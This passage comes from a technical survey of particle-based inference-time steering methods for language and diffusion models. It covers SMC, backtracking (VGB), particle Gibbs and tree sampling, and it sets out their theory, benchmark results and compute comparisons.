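More particles don't remove this bias, because they only bring the sampler closer to this distribution. Exact values don't remove it either. In the two-token example, with V̂ = V* and unlimited particles and candidates, 96% of the texts would start with B instead of the correct 83%. The bias also grows with the length of the text. If one opening is worth 10% more than another and neither value changes for 50 steps, the correct method favours the better opening by a factor of 1.1, while the flawed method favours it by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

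Yadala Chanchu and colleagues ran both versions on their toxic-text task, which uses a small masked diffusion model. With eight particles, eight candidates each and 16 random fillings per estimate, the flawed version produced toxic text 30% of the time and the corrected one 74%. With four candidates and four fillings, doubling the particles from four to eight lowered the flawed version's rate from 13% to 3%. Theory doesn't imply that the bias always lowers the reward, but a sampler that commits early to the particles with the highest estimated rewards depends on estimates made from mostly masked text, which are the least reliable.

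They also compared the methods on fluency, measured by perplexity under GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model being tested wrote ten 100-token continuations for each of 15 prompts, each in 50 denoising steps. The particle methods used four particles and resampled at every step, and the nested methods drew eight candidates per particle. Each estimate used four fillings, and β was 0.1.

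| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 85.3 |
| Best-of-N | 55.5 |
| SMC with the base model as proposal | 49.0 |
| Nested SMC | 42.3 |
| Fully adapted nested SMC | 42.9 |

Nested SMC lowered perplexity by 14% compared with plain SMC, and full adaptation made no clear difference. It isn't certain which runs these numbers describe, because after rounding they match the perplexities the paper reports for the three particle methods in toxicity steering, where perplexity was not the goal. If the numbers come from fluency steering, the reward and the evaluation came from the same model.

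The methods were matched on passes through the diffusion model, but not on reward calls. Nested SMC's extra candidates, like the random fillings, need no further passes, but each candidate needs its own reward estimate. With four fillings per estimate, nested SMC makes 128 reward calls per step, compared with 16 for plain SMC. The paper treats a reward call as typically needing less compute than a pass through the generator. This is doubtful for fluency steering, since GPT-2 XL is far larger than the 12-layer diffusion model whose text it scores.

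## What experiments with particle methods show

For most tasks nobody can compute V*, so it is hard to tell whether a particle method samples from its target or only returns good outputs. Golowich and colleagues therefore began with an artificial task, prompt switching, in which both V* and exact samples from the target are easy to get.

### Sampling error when V* is known

In prompt switching, the base model p is a language model answering one prompt, and the target p′ is the same model answering another. The tilt is φ(x) = p′(x)/p(x), so the value of a prefix is

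V*(x_h) = p′(x_h)/p(x_h).

Giving the model the second prompt produces exact samples from the target. The tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, and mostly 32 particles.

In one test, Golowich and colleagues varied the accuracy of V̂. The prompts for the base model and the target were the same request for a short story, so the two distributions were identical and V* was 1 everywhere. They then distorted V̂ to favour another style, such as a news article. The distortion faded over the text and vanished at the last of 64 tokens. Across 50 styles, SMC's sampling error had a correlation of 0.81 with KL(π_h ‖ π̂_h), the divergence between the true and estimated distributions over prefixes, measured halfway through the text.

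The other test kept V̂ exact and varied the target prompt. Step coverage is practically impossible to compute for a real language model, so the test instead used the average logarithm of the factor by which the target raises a token's probability. Sampling error grew with this quantity too. SMC therefore still has error with exact values when it uses a limited number of particles and draws their steps from the base model.

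Both results agree with the theorems of Golowich and colleagues, which bound SMC's error in terms of step coverage and the accuracy of V̂. But their measure of sampling error is fairly weak. It compares the average log-probability of the tokens at each position, under both prompts, between SMC's texts and the target's, so two distributions can agree on it and still differ. They chose it because 32 particles were too few to bring the full distributions close together, even in this simple task.

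SMC's error fell as the number of particles grew from 2 to 128. It stayed below the error of best-of-N and of importance sampling without resampling, even at equal running time. Best-of-N is a weak baseline in this test because it selects the sample with the highest tilt and isn't designed to match the target distribution.

### Accuracy on maths problems

Golowich and colleagues also tested SMC on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a harder American competition. A small Qwen2.5 model wrote the solutions, and a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored them after each block of 64 tokens, or 128 for AIME. The scores were often unreliable in the middle of a sentence or formula, so the sampler cut each block back to the last full stop, line break or similar mark. SMC and best-of-N each used 32 samples and returned the one with the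 highest final score.

With 100 attempts per problem, SMC's success rate was at least as high as best-of-N's on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and higher on most AIME problems. Earlier studies had reported averages over whole test sets, which could have hidden many problems on which SMC does worse.

For ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues made the reward model's scores more or less extreme and measured the χ² divergence between the true intermediate distributions π_h and the estimated ones π̂_h. This divergence is the average of π_h/π̂_h over samples from π_h, minus 1, which is also the relative variance of the weights that would correct samples from π̂_h. A larger divergence often went with higher accuracy, although their theory suggests the opposite. They measured accuracy as the success rate of a randomly chosen final particle, not the highest-scoring one.

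They suspect that more extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. To see how both can happen, suppose the base model gives three kinds of answer equally often, and the sampler picks among them in proportion to either their scores or the fourth power of their scores.

| Kind of answer | Score | Target | Using the score | Using its fourth power |
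|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Correct, unusual method | 0.6 | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0% | 17% | 1% |
| Share correct | | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| χ² divergence | | 0 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The fourth power raises accuracy from 83% to 99%, but it also makes the unusual method much too rare, and the divergence more than triples.

Low sampling error is therefore more than this task requires. If the target contains only correct answers, a sampler within total variation distance δ of it is right at least 1 − δ of the time, but a sampler much further from the target can also be accurate. Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of performance on such problems should consider whether the sampler covers some part of the target, not whether it matches all of it.

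### How good partial solutions disappear

A particle can lose all its copies in a single round of resampling, and later estimates cannot bring it back. With 32 particles and independent draws, a particle with 2% of the weight has a 0.98³², or about 52%, chance of leaving no copies. Systematic resampling lowers this to 36%. If the particle's weight should have been five times larger, an accurate estimate would have given it about 9% of the total weight and, with independent draws, a less than 5% chance of being lost.

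Resampling also leaves the surviving particles with recent common ancestors. When all weights are equal, two of N independent draws pick the same parent with probability 1/N, and 32 particles trace back to one common ancestor in roughly 60 rounds. With uneven weights, the probability is about one over the effective sample size, so if that size is 8, they trace back to one in around 15 rounds. If each round adds 64 tokens, the final particles of a 2,000-token solution then typically share the first thousand tokens or so. The 32 finished answers therefore give little evidence about whether another opening would have worked better.

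*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a consequence of this in power sampling. This method has no reward, and its target is proportional to p(x)^α with α > 1, which favours texts that are already probable under the model. With α = 4 and 32 particles, a 7-billion-parameter maths model ended with an average of only 1.3 different answers per MATH500 problem.

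Agreement among these answers was a poor sign of correctness. A correctly answered problem showed more agreement than a wrongly answered one in about 70% of comparisons, while the log-probability of the returned text ranked the two correctly in 80%. The answers varied little partly because of common ancestry and partly because a target with α = 4 is itself narrow. At α = 1.5, there were 2.1 different answers on average.

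### Delaying the commitment

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, argue that process reward models cause such losses by giving some partial solutions high scores too early. The sampler then makes many copies of a few particles before their text contains much evidence of whether they will succeed. They found that accuracy on AIME rose with the effective sample size. Part of this correlation could come from differences in problem difficulty, since the solutions to an easy problem may all get similar, high scores.

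Their first remedy, entropic annealing, flattens the weights when too few particles dominate. After t of T steps, it divides the scores by

temperature = (N/ESS) · (1 − t/T).

The method adjusts the particles' weights only in the first half of a run, and only when the effective sample size (ESS) is at most half the number of particles. With 32 particles and an ESS of 4, the temperature near the start is 8. At that temperature, if one particle's weight is 20 times another's before the adjustment, it is only about 1.5 times the other's afterwards.

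The second remedy, look-ahead modulation, extends every particle by one step before resampling. The sampler multiplies each particle's weight by the score of this extra step, then discards the step. This helps when a partial solution looks good but cannot be completed successfully, provided the problem becomes visible one step later.

The table gives accuracy on AIME, in per cent, for two small Qwen3 models. Each figure is the average of five runs at each of five budgets, from 2 to 32 particles or samples.

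| Model and AIME year | Best-of-N | Plain particle filter | With annealing | With annealing and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Annealing alone helped in three of the four cases, and adding look-ahead helped in all four. The gains were mixed on easier test sets. On 128 MATH500 problems, annealing raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60% to 66%, but a 7-billion-parameter model solved only one more problem with it.

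Longer solutions gave stronger evidence of early loss. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the plain filter solved 20.0% of AIME 2025 problems, the annealed filter 18.9% and best-of-N 13.3%. At 12,000 tokens, the plain filter solved 26.6%, fewer than best-of-N (28.8%), while the annealed filter solved 38.9%. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so each difference amounts to a few problems at most.

Giannone and colleagues tested four models on two years of AIME problems and also reported averages weighted toward small or large budgets. In all eight combinations of model and year, annealing gained more over the plain filter when large budgets counted more. When small budgets counted more, annealing did worse than the plain filter in four of the eight. These results conflict with their description of annealing's advantage as largest for small budgets.

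The weights in this study may also contribute to the early commitment. Each step uses the exponential of the current score without dividing by the exponential of the previous score, so a particle that stays ahead has the same lead counted again in each round, as with the missing normaliser in nested SMC. Annealing weakens this repeated counting as well as protecting underrated particles, so we can't tell from its gains how much of the problem comes from overconfident scores. A comparison with correctly divided weights would help to separate the two causes.

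### Images and rewards not used for steering

For images, a higher reward may only mean that the sampler has exploited weaknesses in the reward model, a problem called reward over-optimisation. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes this problem in fine-tuned diffusion models to unreliable reward gradients and to a training objective that concentrates on a few kinds of output. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that fine-tuning also has to be repeated whenever the reward changes. Kim and colleagues report that their tempered SMC sampler avoids over-optimisation and that its gains carry over to rewards it was not steering toward.

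Yoon and colleagues independently tested that sampler and also studied starting particles. They argue that the choice of initial noise matters because steering weakens later. The gradient's effect on each step is proportional to the variance of the fresh noise added at that step, which shrinks to zero near the end.

Their Ψ-Sampler runs a Metropolis–Hastings chain over the initial noise before SMC begins. The difficulty is that the noise for Flux has 65,536 dimensions, and an ordinary gradient-based chain must take tiny steps or it will reject nearly every proposal. Ψ-Sampler instead proposes

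x′ = ρ · x + √(1 − ρ²) · (z + c · g),

where z is new Gaussian noise, g is the gradient of the estimated reward divided by β, and c is a constant. Without g, this mixture keeps the noise exactly Gaussian in any number of dimensions, so the chain can take much larger steps. At the setting they used, ρ is about 0.78.

Every method in the comparison used Flux with 25 denoising steps and the same number of network evaluations. On the first two tasks, methods with random starting noise ran 40 particles, while the others ran 20 and used the other half of their evaluations to choose the starting noise. Both groups ran half as many particles on the aesthetics task. Overlap measures how well objects fit the boxes requested for them, and higher is better.

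| Method | Overlap, steering detector | Overlap, other detector | Counting error, other counter | Aesthetic score used for steering | Match to prompt on aesthetics task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted Diffusion Sampler, random start | 0.417 | 0.402 | 5.3 | 6.85 | 0.970 |
| Tempered SMC, random start | 0.363 | 0.342 | 4.2 | 6.94 | 0.970 |
| Best of many random starts, then SMC | 0.425 | 0.427 | 3.7 | 6.88 | 0.961 |
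| Ψ-Sampler | 0.467 | 0.471 | 2.9 | 7.01 | 0.963 |

Ψ-Sampler's advantage did not shrink when measured with a detector other than the one that steered it, which suggests that it had not merely exploited the steering detector. Counting also improved when measured with a separate counter. On the aesthetics task, Ψ-Sampler's images matched the prompt slightly less well than the Twisted Diffusion Sampler's, but a separate model of human preferences rated them higher.

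The results for tempered SMC partly support Kim and colleagues. Tempered SMC achieved a higher aesthetic score than the Twisted Diffusion Sampler and matched prompts at least as well, but it did worse on layout under both detectors.

Held-out tests don't always favour particle methods. In the trust-region experiments of Wang and colleagues, best-of-8 satisfied more prompts.

There is less evidence on variety. Yoon and colleagues measured how different the predicted images looked from one another after the starting noise had been chosen, and found that variety fell only slightly with larger steps. But they took these measurements before SMC, whose resampling can still fill the final set with near-copies.

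### Steering by the model's own confidence

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward model. When the masked model fills in tokens, the sampler multiplies the particle's weight by the probabilities the model gave those tokens. It resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, and at the end it returns the particle with the highest weight. It therefore favours texts in which the model was confident throughout, whereas ordinary decoding uses only the confidence at the current step.

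With 256-token answers, using four particles instead of a single trajectory raised average accuracy on two maths and two programming test sets from 49.3% to 52.1% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 51.9% to 56.4% for Dream, another diffusion language model. With 512-token answers, the same change raised Dream's score on one programming test from 45.1% to 53.7%, but its score on a set of school maths problems stayed at 78.0%. For LLaDA-1.5, two particles gave most of the improvement.

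Confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to correctness. On the two test sets that Luo and colleagues examined, the most confident of the four final particles was right more often than a random one. They also found that when LLaDA-1.5 wrote its answers in blocks, in 28% of blocks the most probable particle at the end was not the one that had been most probable at the start. Following only the early one would therefore have missed some particles that later became the most probable.

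They also compared the methods with equal computation, using a smaller model that wrote 1,024-token texts. Perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 46.8 for a single trajectory, 38.6 for best-of-N and 25.8 for four particles. A method that remasks some tokens and fills them in again reached 35.5. Perplexity is a favourable measure here, because a sampler that prefers confident tokens produces predictable text. With 16 particles, perplexity fell to 20.5, but the entropy of the texts, a measure of their variety, also fell, from 5.33 for a single trajectory to 5.00.

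Extra particles do not help every problem equally. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used the estimate of Z from an eight-particle power-sampling run to predict where they would help. From it they computed the Rényi entropy,

log Z / (1 − α), where Z = Σ p(x)^α.

This quantity would be log K if a model spread its probability evenly over K texts, so a high value means that the model spreads its probability over many possible solutions. The experiment sorted the 500 MATH500 problems into thirds by the estimate of this quantity and compared runs of the 7-billion-parameter maths model with 8 and 64 particles.

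| Estimated entropy | Accuracy with 8 particles, first run | Gain from 64 particles, first run | Gain from 64 particles, averaged over three runs | Change from repeating 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94.0% | −1.2 points | −0.5 points | −0.3 points |
| Middle | 83.7% | +3.0 points | +2.1 points | +0.4 points |
| High | 46.7% | +5.4 points | +2.8 points | −0.1 points |

The last column shows whether a second attempt would have helped by chance. In the upper two thirds, 64 particles gained 2.3 points more than a repeat with eight (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.4). The effect is probably real, but modest for eight times as many particles.

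This suggests running eight particles on every problem, then rerunning with 64 only where the entropy is high. Across three runs, this policy matched the accuracy of using 64 particles on every problem, with 34% fewer particles on average. But the 34% depends on choosing the best cutoff for each run after seeing the results. Rerunning the same 60% of problems each time gave the same mean accuracy with 27.5% fewer particles. The saving in tokens is probably smaller, because solutions to high-entropy problems tend to be longer.

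### Were the comparisons equal?

An equal number of particles and complete samples doesn't mean an equal amount of computation. The table lists what each comparison held equal and what it left out.

| Comparison | Held equal | Not counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, maths | 32 samples each | Repeated scoring of partial solutions |
| Giannone and colleagues | Number of samples | Repeated scoring, longer solutions, discarded look-ahead steps |
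| Yoon and colleagues | Network evaluations | Reward gradients; no best-of-N baseline |
| Luo and colleagues, 1,024-token texts | Network evaluations | Memory and running time |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | Accuracy, while counting particles | Length of solutions and the wait for a second run |

Scoring makes the largest difference in the maths tests. Best-of-N scores a 2,048-token solution once, while SMC scores it after each of its 32 blocks of 64 tokens. If the reward model reprocesses the whole prefix each time, it processes 33,792 tokens per particle instead of 2,048, or 16.5 times as many. For n equal blocks the factor is (n + 1)/2, so it is 4.5 for a 512-token solution with eight blocks.

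The reward model in these tests is several times as large as the generator. Measured as tokens times parameters, the computation for 32 full-length particles could exceed that for 400 complete samples in best-of-N. Most of this extra work disappears if the reward model stores its intermediate results for text it has already read. Golowich and colleagues name reward-model calls as the main bottleneck, so a comparison at 32 samples each probably favours SMC. Their plot against running time covers only prompt switching, where the same small model supplies the values.

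Best-of-N and SMC also differ in memory use and waiting time. Best-of-N can generate samples one after another and keep only the best so far. SMC has to keep all particles until the next resampling, although copies can share the stored results for their common prefix. On parallel hardware, each SMC round also takes as long as its slowest particle. For images, each reward gradient requires a backward pass through the reward model and usually the decoder, and counts of network evaluations omit this pass.

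The existing results therefore support SMC over best-of-N more strongly at equal sample counts than at equal computation. The matched test by Luo and colleagues is evidence that SMC uses network passes better, but it measures perplexity, not correctness. For maths, a more informative test would give both methods the same hardware and time limit, and let best-of-N draw as many samples as the time allowed.

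## Correcting errors by returning to earlier steps

SMC can recover from an early mistake only if at least one particle without that mistake remains when it becomes visible. Golowich and colleagues prove that every forward-only method of this kind needs more particles as texts get longer, even if all its estimates are within a constant factor of the true values. The alternative is to return to an earlier step and choose again.

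### A random walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues developed value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB). It treats the possible prefixes as a tree. The empty text is the root, each prefix has one branch per possible next token, and the finished texts are the leaves. The uncorrected guided sampler only moves away from the root, but VGB can also return to the parent prefix by deleting the latest token.

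At a prefix x_h, the possible moves have these weights:

- forward to x_{h+1}: p(x_{h+1} | x_h) · V̂(x_{h+1})
- back to the parent: V̂(x_h)

At each step, VGB stays where it is with probability 1/2, a standard way to ensure that the walk settles into a stable distribution. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. It can only move forward from the root and only back from a finished text.

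The forward weights add up to A(x_h), the average of V̂ one step later. Apart from the pauses, the chance of stepping back is therefore V̂(x_h) / (V̂(x_h) + A(x_h)). Suppose A(x_h) is 0.4. If the prefix's own estimate is also 0.4, VGB steps back with probability 1/2. The probability rises to 2/3 if the prefix is overrated at 0.8 and falls to 1/3 if it is underrated at 0.2.

VGB thus uses later information to revise its choices. In the earlier example where the estimate is one step late, the uncorrected sampler picks every bit at random. VGB also picks the next bit at random, but then deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%.

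The finished texts follow the target even when the intermediate estimates are wrong. We can show this by giving each connection in the tree the weight p(x_h)V̂(x_h), where x_h is the longer of the two prefixes it joins. Dividing the weights of all connections at one prefix by that prefix's base probability gives the move weights above, so VGB picks connections in proportion to their weight. In the long run, such a walk crosses every connection equally often in both directions, so it visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished text has a single connection, with weight p(x)V̂(x), which is the target probability up to a constant if V̂ equals the tilt φ on finished texts.

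In the two-token example, suppose V̂ is again 0.3 too high after the first token, so it is 0.4 after A and 0.8 after B. The finished texts that start with A have a total weight of ½ · 0.1 = 0.05, and those that start with B have ½ · 0.5 = 0.25, so the correct share of finished texts, 1/6, start with A. These weights do not depend on V̂, and its errors affect only how long the walk spends at unfinished prefixes and how fast it settles.

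The argument requires the exact tilt at the end. With an approximate tilt, the finished texts follow p(x)V̂(x) instead of the target distribution, and a longer walk does not correct this. But this error enters only once, so it does not grow with the length of the text.

VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for drawing random solutions to a set of constraints, using rough counts of how many solutions each partial assignment still allows. Unlike earlier methods, their walk did not amplify the errors in these counts. For a uniform base model and a tilt of 0 or 1, the counts are value estimates up to a known factor.

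### How long the walk takes

Even with perfect estimates, half of VGB's moves are steps back, so its position follows a random walk with no forward drift. It takes H² moves on average to finish a text of H tokens, or twice that counting the pauses, whereas the uncorrected sampler takes H.

The main theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues assumes that the final tilt is exact and that every other estimate is within a factor 1 + ε of V*. After on the order of

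H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in H, the walk is at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). If it is, the distribution of that text is within a total variation distance δ of the target. If it isn't, the sampler runs again, which brings the total to about H³. Making the walk pause longer at finished texts reduces this to about H², and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods of this type can't do better.

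An error factor of 2 multiplies the number of steps by 16, whatever the length. For 100 tokens, that gives on the order of 160,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding bound for importance weights on complete samples was 27 billion draws.

Trained networks rarely have a bounded error at every prefix. A second theorem assumes only that V̂/V* and V*/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε over the target's prefixes at every length, and it doesn't require the exact tilt. The conclusion is weaker. After on the order of H⁵ · (1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps, VGB gives a text x at least

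π(x) · δ / (48H(1 + ε)²)

of probability, for all texts except a set with target probability δ. With 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a text could still be almost 12,000 times rarer than it should be. This is useful mainly for finding correct answers, since best-of-N on top of VGB then needs a number of draws that grows in proportion to H, not exponentially.

As noted earlier, neither accuracy on the base model's prefixes nor a small difference V̂ − V* would be enough. For example, suppose only one 20-bit string wins. An estimate that gives every prefix of up to ten bits the same tiny value is within 0.001 of the truth on all of them, but it doesn't guide any of the first ten choices.

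### Experiments with VGB

In practice, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first finished text, which the theorems don't cover. This causes no bias when the estimates are exact, but leaves some when they are wrong. In the two-token example with both estimates 0.3 too high, the uncorrected sampler starts with A 33% of the time. VGB stopped at the first finished text starts with A 21% of the time, and the correct rate is 17%. For large vocabularies, Rohatgi and colleagues also replace exact sampling of each move with a heuristic form of rejection sampling.

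The bracket experiment described earlier used a small language model trained on balanced strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square, and tested it on an opening of 16 round brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with two methods that draw several candidate blocks at a time and either keep the best or sample among them. They tried 25 combinations of block length and number of candidates, with up to 32 candidates so that, at the largest settings, the methods queried the base model about as often as VGB did. None was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. On 12 other unusual openings, VGB had a lower value than the uncorrected sampler on a proxy for distance from the target, once the value network had trained for a few passes over its data.

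The second language task was to write a valid test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. A model with half a billion parameters wrote the tests. Both samplers applied the exact tilt at the end, so every output counted was valid. The table gives averages over 20 runs of 1,000 valid outputs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure | VGB | Uncorrected sampler |
|---|---|---|
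| Error in the distribution of test lengths | 69.8 (8.0) | 92.2 (6.6) |
| Share of distinct tests | 37.4% (0.3) | 37.0% (0.4) |

The difference in length error is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the difference in distinct tests could easily be due to chance. The uncorrected sampler did better on a third measure, the mix of object types in the tests, but by less than the standard error. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that some lengths are harder than others, which would bias the uncorrected sampler toward the easier ones.

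VGB can also help without a trained value network. One experiment used it to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", setting V̂ to α^(32−h) for a prefix of h tokens with no "e" and to 0 for any other prefix. Here α is a guess at how often the next token has no "e". If the base model's next token has no "e" with probability s, VGB steps back with probability α/(α + s). At α = 0.9, this is 50% for an ordinary prefix with s = 0.9, and 95% for a prefix like "hamburg", which is hard to continue without an "e" and might have s = 0.05. For a broad range of α, a language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those produced by the usual method of blocking every token that contains "e".

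These gains mostly required extra computation. An exception was the artificial task with odd and even blocks of bits, where good estimates come one bit late. On that task, VGB found a correct text in less time than the uncorrected sampler, and its advantage grew with length.

### Backtracking as particle filtering

VGB follows one text at a time, but it is closely related to SMC. After the walk reaches a prefix x_h, it moves forward from that prefix A(x_h)/V̂(x_h) times on average before returning to the parent. When SMC's proposal uses V̂, each particle's weight is this same ratio, and the weight determines how many copies the particle gets. Under either method, an overrated prefix with V̂ = 0.8 and A = 0.4 is continued 0.5 times on average.

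Golowich and colleagues make the link between VGB and SMC exact for a variant of SMC in which each particle gets its offspring independently of the others. Each particle matches one stretch of VGB's walk that starts at a prefix and returns there without visiting that prefix's parent in between. VGB thus explores branches one after another, while SMC advances them all together. This suggests a way to run VGB in parallel, but they say it is unclear how generally that would be efficient.

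They also prove stronger guarantees for SMC. Under the same average condition on V̂, and with bounded step coverage, SMC gets close to the target in total variation distance using a number of particles that grows as H². Under the uniform condition, SMC with an added acceptance test needs about as much total work as VGB, but can do that work in parallel over H rounds.

### Rerunning the filter around a finished sample

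Particle Gibbs keeps SMC's parallel particles and adds repeated passes. Dang and colleagues apply it to masked diffusion models for text, where one pass goes like this:

1. Take a complete denoising trajectory from the previous pass as the reference. The first one comes from the base model.
2. Run SMC with k particles, one of which follows the reference at every step.
3. At each resampling, keep the reference and redraw the other k − 1 particles from all k, so they can copy the reference and then continue differently.
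4. At the end, pick one of the k trajectories by weight as the next reference.

In a single SMC pass, unlucky resampling can eliminate a good trajectory, and the sampler can't use information that becomes available only at the end. In this method, the reference trajectory survives the whole pass, and other trajectories can branch off from it at any step. Unlike Metropolis–Hastings on whole trajectories, the method can keep the good first half of a trajectory and replace the second. Its distribution also converges to the target as the number of passes grows, even with only two particles, whereas plain SMC needs a growing number of particles to converge.

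Dang and colleagues assume exact intermediate values in their proof. It would be enough for the same state to always get the same positive estimate, because the intermediate estimates then cancel as they do in SMC. More seriously, their published pseudocode counts the final reward twice, because it resamples the finished texts by their last weights and then picks the new reference in proportion to exp(r/β). With many particles and accurate estimates, the result would follow p(x) · exp(2r(x)/β), as if β were half as large. Picking uniformly after the resampling would avoid this. The code used for the experiments may differ from the pseudocode.

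The main test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the block-by-block LLaDA setup described earlier. The fixed version used eight particles in every pass. The adaptive version started from the model's most confident answer and ran further passes only if the final score was below a threshold.

| Particle budget | SMC | Particle Gibbs, fixed | Particle Gibbs, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
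| 2 | 81.96% | not tested | 84.76% |
| 4 | 88.55% | not tested | 90.07% |
| 16 | 92.32% | 93.25% | 94.24% |

The adaptive version used 1.9 and 2.9 particles on average in the first two rows. The fixed version is the fairer test of repeated passes, and its advantage at 16 particles is about 12 of GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test problems. The adaptive version gained more, but it skips problems whose first answer scores well, which SMC could also do but did not in this comparison.

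With few particles and a single pass, reserving one particle for the reference lowers the share of acceptable sentences. In the earlier grammar test with random fillings, four particles gave 48% acceptable sentences with plain SMC and 30% with particle Gibbs. With 64 particles, particle Gibbs gave 89% and plain SMC 83%. All these runs used one pass, so they don't measure whether further passes improve the samples.

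Repeated passes also change late steps more often than early ones. With eight equally weighted particles, a trajectory traced backward from the end joins the reference with probability 1/8 at each resampling. A 512-token answer has 16 blocks, so only about one pass in nine replaces the first block. Using more particles per pass makes early changes more likely, but the same budget then allows fewer passes.

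Dang and colleagues take a rising effective sample size as a sign of convergence. In runs of eight passes with eight particles, it rose from 5.6 to 7.8. But the effective sample size is also high when the particles have become copies of one text, because copies have equal weights, so the rise is weak evidence of convergence.

### Passing rewards back through a tree

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* keeps every path it has tried. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to denoising. Each node of the tree is a noisy state with a value estimate and a count of visits, and its children are possible next states drawn from the base model. The sampler repeats four steps:

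1. Selection: starting at the root, move to a child with probability proportional to its V̂.
2. Expansion: at a node that has few children for its number of visits, draw a new child from the base model.
3. Rollout: denoise the new child to the end and add the whole path to the tree.
4. Backup: score the finished sample and recompute V̂ along the path, setting each parent's V̂ to the average of its children's.

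Suppose two noisy states both have V̂ = 0.4, and the first has children with values 0.2 and 0.6. A new rollout from the first state ends with a tilt of 1, which raises that state's estimate to (0.2 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.6. The next selection then picks it with probability 60% instead of 50%. The estimates come from clean, finished samples, so they avoid the errors of scoring a blurred prediction. In the two-dimensional tests described earlier, they had lower bias and variance than both the one-step shortcut and a single deterministic completion.

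The samples converge to the target for any bounded reward as the number of rollouts grows. Until then, the tree contains only the samples finished so far, so drawing many more samples than it contains mostly returns repeats.

The image tests steered unconditional models toward a chosen class of handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance after a million network evaluations. This distance measures how much the overall statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

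| Method | Single digits | Even or odd digits | Photograph classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMC | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.313 |
| Tempered SMC | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.241 |
| Tree sampling | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.195 |

The lead is clear for digits and smaller for photographs, where the classifier that supplied the reward was only about 85% accurate. On the photographs, plain SMC had a higher average reward than tree sampling but less variety, which suggests that it concentrated on a few easy images.

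For users who want one good sample, a search version always moves to the child with the highest total of its score and a bonus for being rarely visited. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 difficult prompts, it matched best-of-N with as little as a fifth of the computation. When the reward was an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, SMC scored higher than the search version, but its images were visibly over-optimised. The paper suggests that averaging protects the search version from this, since a rare spike in reward barely raises the value of the states before it. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the text experiments passed back the maximum instead and still produced varied, high-scoring sentences.

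### Parallelism, memory and length

| | VGB | Particle Gibbs | Tree sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in parallel | Only separate walks | The particles within a pass | Rollouts within a batch |
| Must wait for | Every previous move | The previous pass | Rewards from earlier batches |
| Keeps in memory | One prefix | k current states and one full trajectory | Every state explored |
| Work as length H grows | About H² moves, if errors are uniformly bounded | H rounds per pass, unknown number of passes | Up to H steps per rollout, unknown number of rollouts |

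For a text of 500 tokens, H² is 250,000 sequential moves. If the steps are 20 sentences instead, it is 400, though each move is then a whole sentence and takes longer to draw. Particle Gibbs has no such bound, and Dang and colleagues leave its speed of convergence open. Three of its passes over 500 steps take 1,500 rounds, but there is no guarantee that three are enough.

Tree sampling uses the most memory. Storing a thousand 50-step paths for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 16,384 numbers per state at two bytes each, would take about 1.6 gigabytes, or less if the paths share states. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* runs rollouts in batches to save time, but batches that are too large would lose the feedback between rollouts that the method relies on. Once the tree is built, drawing from it takes no further passes through the network. Tree sampling is therefore better suited to drawing many samples for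 the same prompt and reward than to producing a single answer, which still requires building the whole tree.
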